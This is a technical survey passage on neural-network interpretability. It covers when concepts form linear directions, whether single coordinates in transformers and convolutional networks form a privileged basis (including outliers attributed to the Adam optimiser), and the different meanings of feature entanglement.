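Changing one concept without changing another generally requires a different vector from the one used to measure it. Let γ_W = (1, 0) be the direction from male to female, along which we measure gender, and γ_Z = (1, 1) the direction from English to French. Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of a female word by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of a French word by (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) instead still raises the log-odds of a female word by 1 but leaves the log-odds of a French word unchanged.

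*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains this gap by treating activation differences and probe weights as different kinds of object. If we change coordinates by replacing every activation h with Ah, the difference between two activations changes from v to Av. Probe weights w, however, must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A applied to w) to give the same readings. Both are stored as lists of d numbers, so it's easy to use one as the other.

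The same reasoning applies to image classifiers without attention. A ResNet ends with a softmax over dot products, so its log-odds for "zebra" against "horse" are (w_zebra − w_horse) · h plus a constant. In an image classifier, adding a probe direction to the activations can therefore also change unrelated properties.

### What angles and lengths mean

The gender and language directions in the example are 45 degrees apart, but we learn nothing about the model from this angle. If we replace every word vector (a, b) with (a − b, b) and every context vector (a, b) with (a, a + b), all the dot products between contexts and words stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the gender direction is now (1, 0) and the language direction is (0, 1), so they are 90 degrees apart.

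Training optimises only the model's predictions, so Park and colleagues conclude that it does not determine an inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles. They propose choosing one, the causal inner product, in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Gender and language can vary independently, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but a change from English to French and a change from English to Russian can't. They estimate the causal inner product from the model's word vectors. With it, the measuring vector and the changing vector coincide, as they do in the example, where (1, −1) becomes (1, 0) in the new coordinates.

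Park and colleagues found directions for a variety of concepts in the language model LLaMA-2, and the directions for independent concepts were close to perpendicular. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests it on more than 900 related concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

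The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the smallest LLaMA-2, are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply to both papers, reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't according to the theory. Lee and colleagues also cite a finding that whitening, a rescaling of the word vectors that removes their correlations, can make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

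Angles between activations in hidden layers are more arbitrary in some places than in others. Yao and colleagues point out that we can multiply all of an attention head's queries by an invertible matrix and all its keys by the inverse transpose without changing any attention scores. This can change the angle between two queries, so that angle isn't determined by what the model computes. The multiplication doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out comparing angles there.

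A convolutional network allows a more limited change of the same kind. Since ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x), we can double a channel inside a block and halve the weights that read it without changing the network's output. This turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

A transformer layer normalises each token before processing it, so a feature of strength α has an effective strength of roughly α/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the token's coordinates. A feature of strength 4 counts as 2 in a token with σ = 2, and as 1 in a token with σ = 4. In the high-norm tokens of DINOv2, which are about ten times as long as others, a feature of ordinary strength would count for about a tenth as much. A trained ResNet rescales every image in the same way, because its batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for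 each channel, saved from training.

The ResNet's problem comes from the ReLU after each addition. If a block receives (2, 1) and computes (1, −3), the sum is (3, −2) and the output is (3, 0). Computing (1, −1) would have given the same output. Contributions to a ResNet's running sum therefore add up only while the total stays positive, whereas a transformer keeps the whole sum.

### Whether linear interfaces force linear features

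Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of language transformers makes linear features unavoidable. Their argument has four premises:

1. The residual stream is a running sum to which each layer adds its output.
2. Some parts of the model read the stream through linear maps. These are the path by which attention carries values from one token to another, and the final matrix that turns a token vector into scores for the next word.
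3. These maps use the same weights at every position and in every context.
4. The feature f occurs in more than one context, and a fixed combination φ of a linear map's outputs gives its value in all of them: φ · W h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c.

Setting w = Wᵀφ turns the last premise into w · h(c) = g(f(c)). If one text names France and another mentions "the country of the Eiffel Tower", both express the feature "France", so their activations must have the same projection onto w and can differ only at right angles to it. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the part of the activation relevant to the feature lies in the same subspace in every context, and that this subspace is a line for a yes-or-no feature. They also show that layer normalisation maps such a line to another fixed line, changing only the feature's strength from token to token.

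Premise 4 already contains most of this conclusion, since it assumes that one fixed linear readout works in every context. The theorem then identifies that readout with a direction. It does not show which features have such a readout, and a feature that only an MLP uses doesn't need one. For example, an MLP can compute the distance between two quantities a and b as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|, although no single direction in the plane of a and b measures it. Saurez and colleagues accept that features used to compute attention scores may also be exceptions. In addition, the direction w measures the feature, but the network may write the feature along a different direction.

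Saurez and colleagues tested the role of the output layer by training a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear layer. In one run the model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a non-linear output layer allows the layer before it to be non-linear. This supports their explanation for the last layer, but in an ordinary transformer the middle layers are also followed by MLPs.

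They also predict that the activation for a word such as "France" points in the direction of the feature France. On four data sets, in between 86% and 98% of the attention heads in LLaMA3-8B, the activation for a class name was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. With only the names as directions, the best head assigned 84% of examples to the correct one of six animal classes and 52% to the correct one of six emotions. Both figures are for the best of about a thousand heads, so a typical head would do worse. In GPT-2 Small, the best head classified only 25% of the animal examples correctly, where guessing would give 17%.

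The same model can represent one relation linearly and another not, so architecture can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and colleagues on two language models, GPT-J and OLMo. A linear map could take the vector for a country to the vector for its capital, but no such map worked for companies and their chief executives. Linear maps tended to work when the two names often occurred together in the training data. The models use the same interfaces for both relations, so the difference must come from training.

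### Whether the argument covers convolutional networks

Little in the argument is specific to transformers. A ResNet also has a running sum, uses the same weights at every position and ends with a linear classifier. Its classifier multiplies the average of the 49 positions in the last grid by a weight vector w for each class, and it makes no difference whether we average or multiply first:

w · (1/49) Σ h_ij = (1/49) Σ (w · h_ij)

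Each position therefore adds its own evidence for the class, and w has the same meaning at all 49 positions. A standard ViT's classifier takes only the class token as input, so it doesn't constrain the patch tokens in this way. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that single patch tokens predict the class poorly unless the ViT was trained to classify from the average of its patch tokens. If linear interfaces make directions consistent, directions should be more consistent across positions in a ResNet's last grid than across a standard ViT's patch tokens.

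The parallel is weaker in earlier layers. A convolutional filter is linear and uses the same weights at every position, but a ReLU follows almost immediately, so later layers receive its output only after clipping. A 3×3 filter also has nine weight vectors, one for each offset, so it can respond to one direction at the centre and another at the position to the left. In attention, once the tokens are normalised and the attention weights are fixed, the remaining operations are all linear. The nearest equivalent in a ResNet is the learned projection between stages, but a ReLU follows that too.

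Neither architecture guarantees that a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, the width changes from 256 to 512 after the first stage, so a direction from the first stage isn't defined in the second. In a transformer the widths match, but the same feature can still have different directions in different layers. When attention copies a feature from one token to another, it multiplies the feature's direction by two weight matrices, and the result generally points in a different direction. The logit lens, a method that applies the final output matrix to middle layers, doesn't correct for these changes. Its successor, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer.

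Linear methods often work best in the middle layers of language models. Lee and colleagues report that, in a 28-layer model, probing and changing six features, including refusal and truthfulness, both worked best at layer 15. But Park and colleagues' theorems apply only to the last layer, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Why an additive stream is not a linear network

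John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, disputes the common argument that linear methods must suit transformers because the residual stream is a sum. He asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. The stream at a late layer is the sum of everything that earlier layers added, but each addition depends non-linearly on the stream below it. If we add a vector v at one layer, the inputs and outputs of every later layer change, so the change at the end need not be v or any simple function of v.

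A stream with a single coordinate can show this. Suppose the next layer adds ReLU(h − 1) to h. If h starts at 0, the result is 0. Adding 1 to h first makes the result 1, and adding 2 makes it 3, so doubling the change triples the effect. If h starts at 2, the result is 3, and adding 1 to h first raises it to 5, which is twice the effect the same change had when h started at 0.

Hewitt adds that we can write any layered network as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, by giving the latest layer a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Transformers therefore have no special advantage in taking this form. His objection applies equally to ResNets, where the ReLU after each addition is another source of non-linearity.

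Researchers often leave layer normalisation out of their analyses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that for one fixed input it only shifts and rescales the token, so researchers can absorb most of it into the neighbouring weights. That's reasonable for describing a single run of the model, but once we add v, the input is no longer fixed and the scale changes too.

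Hewitt agrees with Saurez and colleagues that the scores are a linear function of the last layer's activations, but they differ over how much this explains about earlier layers. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors in middle layers often changes a model's behaviour as intended, and he suggests that residual connections make it easier to learn functions that use addition. On this view, the architecture encourages linear features but doesn't guarantee them, which fits better with the contrast between capitals and chief executives. Barez and colleagues similarly call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

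### A board in one vector and a board on a grid

Two networks that play board games show what a direction in activation space can represent in each architecture. Li and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players turn over each other's discs on an 8×8 board. The network learned to predict legal moves without receiving a picture of the board. Researchers tried to recover the state of all 64 squares from the vector of a single token, using a separate set of probe weights for each square.

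The accuracy of linear probes depended on how researchers labelled the discs on the board. Lee and colleagues report that probes for black against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and probes on a middle layer reached 99%.

The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two features. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. If the network stores m and t along two directions, no linear probe on those directions can separate black from white, because black corresponds to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The direction for "mine" keeps its meaning throughout the game, but because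 players normally alternate, it indicates a black disc at one token and a white disc at the next. Whether a direction means the same thing at every position can therefore depend on which feature we use to describe it.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by moving a token's vector along a square's direction, which turned a disc from "mine" to "yours". The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, so the network uses these directions to predict moves.

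Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. Its network combines convolutions with recurrence and has a grid of channels that lines up with the squares of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the channels at one square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. They could read a planned route by applying the same probe across the grid. By adding the probe's vectors at squares along a different route, they could make the agent follow that route instead.

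Othello-GPT and the Sokoban agent both represent facts about squares as directions, but they handle location differently. Othello-GPT uses a different direction for each square, so "mine" at one corner and "mine" at the opposite corner are separate directions within the same vector. The Sokoban agent uses the same direction for "push left" across the whole board, and the position in the grid identifies the square. Editing two squares in Othello-GPT changes the same list of numbers twice, so one edit can disturb the other. In the Sokoban agent, the two edits initially affect separate numbers.

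This difference comes partly from the input format, not just from convolution and attention. The Sokoban agent receives its board as a grid, whereas Othello-GPT receives a list of moves and has no place set aside for each square. A transformer given an Othello board as 64 tokens, one per square, could also store each square's state at its token.

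## Whether single coordinates carry meaning

A direction in a token's vector, such as the one for "mine" at a corner of the Othello board, can involve all of the vector's coordinates. A single coordinate is a direction that involves only one. If single-coordinate directions are no different from any others, then a researcher who collects the inputs that make coordinate 17 large is studying an arbitrary direction.

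Single coordinates differ from other directions in a network's representation space if the network has a privileged basis, a set of axes that its architecture or training singles out. The architecture singles out axes when some operation handles each coordinate separately, which we can check from the design. Training can also single out axes, but we can only detect this by measuring trained networks. Even a privileged axis may not represent a single feature, since many units respond to several unrelated features.

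### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

Let the row vector x be one token in the residual stream. A layer reads the stream by multiplying the normalised token by a matrix W_in, and writes to it by adding aW_out, where a is whatever the layer has computed. Now take any rotation R, which is a matrix with RRᵀ = I, and make three replacements:

x → xR, W_in → RᵀW_in, W_out → W_outR

The layer now receives xRRᵀW_in = xW_in, the same numbers as before. It computes the same a and adds aW_outR, so the new stream is (x + aW_out)R, the old stream rotated. If we also multiply the initial token vectors by R and the final output matrix by Rᵀ, the model gives the same output for every input, although every coordinate of its stream has changed.

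For example, a token (3, 1) read with weights (2, −1) gives 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. Rotating both by 45° changes the token to (1.41, 2.83) and the weights to (2.12, 0.71), but the result is still 5.

Normalisation need not single out individual coordinates. Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, √(Σx_i²/d). This divisor depends only on the vector's length, so a rotation doesn't change it. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g_i, which does depend on the choice of axes. But multiplying by the gains and then by W_in is the same as multiplying by the single matrix diag(g)W_in, so we can absorb the gains into the weights before rotating. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1) but no individual axis.

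### Why ReLU rules out rotation

Take a layer with two units whose values before the ReLU are z = (1, −1), and rotate by 45°:

ReLU, then rotate: (1, −1) → (1, 0) → (0.71, 0.71)

Rotate, then ReLU: (1, −1) → (1.41, 0) → (1.41, 0)

Rotating the activations before a ReLU changes its output, and the next layer can't always undo the change. For example, ReLU leaves (1, 2) and (0, 3) as they are, so later layers can tell them apart. If we first rotate them 45° counterclockwise, they become (−0.71, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12), and ReLU turns both into (0, 2.12).

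If we reorder the units of a ReLU layer, or multiply each by a positive number, we can adjust the neighbouring weights to keep the network's computation the same. No other transformation of the units allows this, so the layer's axes are fixed except for their order and scale.

### What acts on the running sum in each design

Whether a network's main representation has a privileged basis depends on the operations applied to it. A standard transformer multiplies the residual stream by dense matrices, and each output can depend on every coordinate, so nothing in the architecture distinguishes any one coordinate from a random direction.

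A ResNet block also applies a dense matrix to its channels, as a 1×1 convolution, but the ReLU at the end of the previous block has already fixed the axes by acting on each channel separately.

ConvNeXt applies no ReLU to its running sum, but each of its blocks starts with spatial filters that act on one channel at a time. Suppose that, at some offset, the filters of two channels have weights 1 and 3. In axes rotated by 45°, the same operation is the matrix

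(2, −1)
(−1, 2)

so each new channel would have to read from the other, which a per-channel filter can't do. The channels are interchangeable with their rotations only if their filters are identical. The constant-width ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 both hold 768 numbers per position, yet only ConvNeXt has an architectural reason for those particular 768 axes.

Transformers have privileged axes inside their blocks. The MLP of ViT-B/16 applies GELU separately to each of its 3,072 hidden units. Applying GELU and then rotating by 45° takes (1, −1) to about (0.71, 0.48), while rotating first takes it to about (1.30, 0), so the hidden units are as fixed as those of a ReLU layer. Attention heads are also distinct components, because each computes its own softmax. We can reorder the heads but generally can't blend them, although we can still rotate the coordinates inside a head.

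### Network Dissection

Architecture can fix a network's axes without making them meaningful. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether the channels of trained convolutional networks match concepts people recognise. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers.

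For each channel, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged the feature map to the size of the label map and marked the area M where the channel was above its threshold. They then compared M with the area L that carries a concept's label, using the intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

with both areas summed over the whole collection. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, "lamp" covers 2,000 and the two areas share 200, the score is 200/2,800 = 0.07. Any score above 0.04 made the channel a detector for that concept. This is a low bar, though human raters accepted most of the resulting labels in the last convolutional layer. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues counted its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one channel detects.

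Network Dissection examined conv5, the last convolutional layer in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. When the layer's 256 units were rotated at random, the number of distinct concepts detected by single units fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. This contradicts earlier research, which found single units no more interpretable than random combinations of units.

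Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed in a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, that the rotation removed no information. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the three layers above them, with and without a random rotation in between. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. A layer can therefore lose most of its readable channels and still be almost as useful to the layers after it.

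The rotation was harmless because it came after the ReLU, where the next layer's dense matrix could undo it. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the values before the nonlinearity instead. They used a small convolutional network that correctly classified 92% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They rotated one layer, froze it, retrained everything above it and then moved up to the next layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights.

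The 80% fall shows that AlexNet's channels match concepts better than random directions do. Bau and colleagues did not search for directions that match better than the channels, so such directions may exist.

Training also affects how well channels line up with concepts. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation than in one without, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50%). They suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more easily during training. Both networks have ReLUs, so a privileged basis in the architecture doesn't determine how many concepts end up on single channels.

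### Outlier coordinates in trained transformers

The coordinates of the residual stream in trained transformer language models look different from those along other axes, although by the rotation argument they should look the same. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported a few unusual coordinates in the layer outputs of six models from the BERT family. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters but significantly disrupted performance. Tim Dettmers later found coordinates in large language models with values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinates.

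Elhage, Lasenby and Olah asked why these large values sit on single coordinates in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would spread across all d of them, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each. In their 200-million-parameter model, whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached extreme values.

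They measured the effect with kurtosis, which compares the fourth power of the deviations from the mean with the square of the variance:

K = mean((x_i − x̄)⁴) / [mean((x_i − x̄)²)]²

The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are approximately normally distributed, so their kurtosis is about 3. A vector with one entry of 10 and 99 zeros has a kurtosis of about 98. Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis of each token's activations across coordinates and averaged it over many tokens. The average was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

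To find the cause, they replaced layer normalisation, which depends slightly on the axes, with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme. *BERT Busters* had attributed the outliers in BERT to large gains and offsets on the same coordinate throughout the model. Such gains may contribute in BERT, but outliers evidently form without them.

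Limited numerical precision was another possible explanation, because adding a large number to a small one loses digits, and separate coordinates would avoid that. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model by the recipe above, its loss barely changed. They also trained new models that rotate the activations at every read and write. These models learned equally well, and K in their residual streams was about 3.

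In one of these models, all the layers used the same rotation. The outliers disappeared from its residual stream but reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the axes the layers compute in. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, and only slight traces of outliers remained. The outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed them to the optimiser, Adam.

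### How Adam singles out coordinates

Adam is the usual method for updating the weights of a language model. For each weight w with gradient g, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and then changes the weight by

Δw = −η m / (√v + ε)

where η sets the step size and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so every weight moves by about η however large or small its gradient is.

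Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so the path of training depends on the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign, Adam moves them in the direction (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45°, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves in the direction (1, 1) of those axes, which is (1.41, 0) in the original ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts a multiple of the gradient, moves in the original direction (3, 1) whichever axes are used.

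Changing the optimiser removes the effect. The blog post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a language model with 12 million parameters developed outlier coordinates when trained with Adam on short stories, but had no privileged basis when trained with SGD. But Adam and SGD differ in more than how they treat axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a more specific test using OrthoAdam, an optimiser that rotates the gradients before computing Adam's averages, then rotates the resulting update back. This keeps Adam's adaptive steps but applies them along other axes. It greatly reduced the kurtosis and effectively eliminated the outliers.

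*S2D* (2026) cites further results that fit this explanation, including that making Adam less adaptive reduced the outliers in some models. It concludes that the outliers' extreme size is mainly a by-product of optimisation, not something the model needs. This is compatible with the damage reported in *BERT Busters*, because a trained network can depend on its outlier coordinates even if training could have produced an equally good network without them.

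If Adam is the cause, newer optimisers may have a weaker effect on individual coordinates. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, show that several of these optimisers, including SOAP and Muon, work roughly like versions of Adam run in axes rotated to fit the current gradient. Their experiments concern training speed, so the weaker effect on coordinates remains a prediction.

Outliers show that some axes become special during training, but not what those axes represent. A coordinate can have an enormous value on almost every token and carry little information about the text.

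### Matching units between training runs

Another test is to train the same network twice from different random starting weights. If features align with particular axes for a reason, the units of one network should have counterparts in the other. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared such pairs using three kinds of mapping. Linear regression can combine the units in any proportions. Procrustes matching can only rotate or reflect the whole set. Permutation matching can only reorder the units, pairing each with one unit in the other network.

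Suppose one network has two units with values (a, b). If a second network has (b, a), all three methods find a perfect match. If it has ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), permutation generally fails but the other two methods succeed. If it has (a + b, b), only linear regression can match them exactly.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to ResNets and VGG networks, using the value at the centre of each feature map. Linear regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes matching, so a rotation accounts for most of what the two networks have in common. Permutation matching scored lower. To test whether the axes themselves matched, they randomly rotated one network's channels and repeated the permutation matching. The table gives the range of correlations across the layers of each network trained on ImageNet.

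| Network | Original channels | After rotation | Advantage of original channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 | 10–202% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 | 3–181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 | 22–81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 | 42–90% |

The original channels matched better than the rotated ones in every layer, though in some layers of ResNet-50 the difference was very small. With CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images, the advantage vanished in at least one of ResNet-50's layers. Rotation also reduced alignment in a ResNet-50 trained without labels, by about 15% on average.

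Brown and colleagues had reached a more negative conclusion about convergence. They trained pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found that the correlation between matched units stayed far below 1, even in networks 32 times as wide as the standard one. At most widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that trained networks matched better, and the disagreement may come from the networks and the measure used. But neither group found a near-perfect match between units. A ReLU layer can still have meaningful axes in each training run, even if those axes differ between runs.

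Kapoor and colleagues compared the class tokens of separately trained ViT-B/16 vision transformers. Rotation made no detectable difference to the permutation scores, and they concluded that the runs share no privileged axes. They argue that if ReLU activations must stay non-negative after a rotation, the rotation matrix can't contain negative entries, and the only such matrices are permutations. This assumes that the activations reach all parts of the non-negative region. ViTs use GELU instead, which they say gives them more freedom to rotate. GELU can't be the whole reason, since it also fixes the axes of the units it acts on. The class token rotates freely because it is in the residual stream, where no such function acts on single coordinates.

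Networks trained from different random starts can still end up with the same axes if they share their early layers. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from a new random start. In both ConvNeXt and ViT, the units in the later layers then matched those of the original network much better. The later layers have to use what the frozen blocks add to the running sum, so they apparently end up with the same axes.

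### A theorem about hard tasks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that Kapoor and colleagues looked for privileged axes in the wrong part of the transformer. The theory starts from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it should resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) turns one layer's values into the other's. They call the layers strongly aligned if the units themselves match, apart from order and scale.

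Their basic theorem says that weak alignment forces strong alignment under three conditions:

1. The networks are exactly weakly aligned at two successive layers, for every input in the task. The theorem compares values before the nonlinearity.
2. Between these layers, both networks apply ReLU, or its smooth relative softplus, to each unit separately.
3. The units are "used". For ReLU, this means that the task's inputs put a unit on both sides of zero and that the next layer gives it a non-zero weight.

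Suppose network A has two units before its ReLU and network B has the same two values rotated by 45°, so the networks are weakly aligned. After the ReLU, A's response bends along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, and B's bends along z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂. An affine map can stretch or shift a response but can't move a bend to a different set of inputs. If the networks' next layers use these bends, those layers won't be weakly aligned. So if the networks are weakly aligned at both layers, their units must match.

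The number of matching units depends on the task's difficulty. If a network of this architecture needs at least m used units to reach a given loss, and network A's layer has d units, then the share of A's units that match is at least m/d. For example, if the layer has 768 units and the task needs 600, at least 78% must match.

A further theorem shows that, under stronger assumptions, weak alignment at the final layer alone implies strong alignment in the layers before it. The layers must be minimal, with no redundant units, and the weights must avoid an exceptional set of values that has zero volume among all possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, since real networks never match exactly. But they have not calculated the constants in these versions for any actual network, nor do they establish whether trained networks are minimal or whether training avoids the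 exceptional set.

For transformers, the theory predicts strong alignment in the MLP's hidden units and the attention heads, but only weak alignment in the residual stream. If so, the class-token test would find no shared axes even if two ViTs had closely matching MLP units. This explanation of the result is plausible, and the rotation argument supports it, but it rests on theory. Repeating the permutation test on the 3,072 MLP hidden units of two ViTs would test it directly.

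The two groups also disagree about why networks converge on similar representations. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the Procrustes alignment between their convolutional networks appeared in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), long before accuracy peaked. They take this as evidence that shared inputs and architecture matter more than the final solution to the task. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems apply to networks that already solve the task and don't specify when alignment should appear. Because Procrustes matching doesn't depend on the choice of axes, the early alignment is also weak evidence about when individual units line up.

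### Rotating the coordinates of language models

A preprint by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, complicates both positions. They applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They recorded each coordinate's average activation for each of 627 sentences. They then used part of the sentences to match every coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, and measured the correlation between the two on the rest.

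The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. An optimised rotation did much better than either. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random but far from the best available.

They also matched single coordinates with properties of words and sentences, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The original coordinates again did better on average than random directions, by 0.018 to 0.054 depending on the property. So the coordinates carry slightly more meaning, which kurtosis alone could not show.

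To see when the effect arises, de Varda and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. At each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they compared two models trained with different random seeds and data orders. Before training, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003, not distinguishable from zero. By the end it had risen to 0.014, and most of the increase came after about 60 billion words or word pieces. Kapoor and colleagues had found that Procrustes alignment between Pythia models peaks at around 8 to 10 billion, so the overall geometry seems to converge early in training, long before the individual axes do.

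Caution is warranted because all 12 comparisons between models involve the same reference, Pythia-160M, so they are not independent. The training result comes from only one pair of models at each size, and even the largest models are small by current standards. The matching also lets many coordinates share the same partner, so it is less strict than the one-to-one pairing that Kapoor and colleagues used.

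Coordinates with unusually large values could also affect the result. Suppose two coordinates have values 20a and b, where a and b vary by similar amounts. After a 45° rotation, both new coordinates mostly reflect a, and neither matches b well. The original axes would score better even if only their unequal scales distinguished them. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token and any final punctuation or special token because the huge activations on these tokens had inflated the results. Coordinates that are large on ordinary tokens could still have a similar effect, unless the analysis equalises their scales before rotating.

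If the result holds up, Yamins and Nayebi's theory neither explains it nor rules it out. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the coordinates get their meaning from the MLP. Adam adjusts each weight from a hidden unit to a stream coordinate separately. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few hidden units could then respond to the same things they do. The result also does not necessarily conflict with the ViT finding, since a gap of 0.02 would be easy to miss when comparing a few models.

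De Varda and colleagues also report that the original axes come much closer to the optimum in convolutional networks than in language models. They suggest that language may force a model to reuse the same coordinates for many purposes, from grammar to meaning. But the two kinds of network differ in architecture as well as modality. Convolutional networks typically apply a ReLU to their channels, while language models apply nothing comparable to their residual streams. This could explain the result even if language plays no special role.

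## What it means for features to be entangled

Many researchers would call a coordinate entangled if a language model uses it for both grammar and meaning. They also use the word for several other properties of a representation, and a network can have one of these properties without the others.

### Five meanings of the word

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Researchers look for such units by collecting the inputs that strongly activate a unit and counting the unrelated groups among them. In a layer with three units, for example, the first might output 1 for cats and 1 for cars, the second might output 1 for cats and −1 for cars, and the third might output the brightness of the image. The first unit is polysemantic, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features and the second unit distinguishes cats from cars perfectly.

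Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, by directions that are not all perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. If W_i is the vector for feature i and Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

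A feature has a score of 1 if its direction is orthogonal to every other feature's. Two features that point in opposite directions have a score of 1/2 each. If a layer with two units uses three directions 120° apart to represent edges at three different angles, each feature has a score of 2/3, so the layer is in superposition. Its units are not polysemantic, though, because they respond only to edges.

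Research on disentangled representations defines entanglement relative to the factors that generated the data, such as the size and colour of an object. A representation is disentangled if a change in one factor changes only one coordinate. One measure of this, the mutual information gap, takes the two coordinates that have the highest mutual information with a factor and divides the difference between those two values by the factor's entropy. Suppose a program draws rectangles by choosing a width and a height, and a network represents them with two coordinates, the area and the ratio of width to height. There are as many coordinates as factors, and each has a clear meaning, but the representation is entangled because widening a rectangle changes both coordinates.

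Classes overlap when their activations occupy the same region, which we can measure by the error of the best linear classifier. They can overlap even in a unit that has one meaning and depends on one factor. For example, a unit that measures only an animal's size can have the same value for a small dog and a large cat. The poor accuracy of class probes on a standard ViT's patch tokens is another example of class overlap.

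Finally, a representation can mix what a thing is with where it is. We can measure this by training a probe to recognise an object at one position and testing it at another. The probe would fail on Othello-GPT, which has a separate direction for each square. It would also fail on a layer with 64 units that each record who owns the disc on one square, even though every unit has a single meaning.

### Five features in two dimensions

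Elhage and colleagues built a small network to show how superposition can arise. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into m numbers, h = Wx, and tries to rebuild the list:

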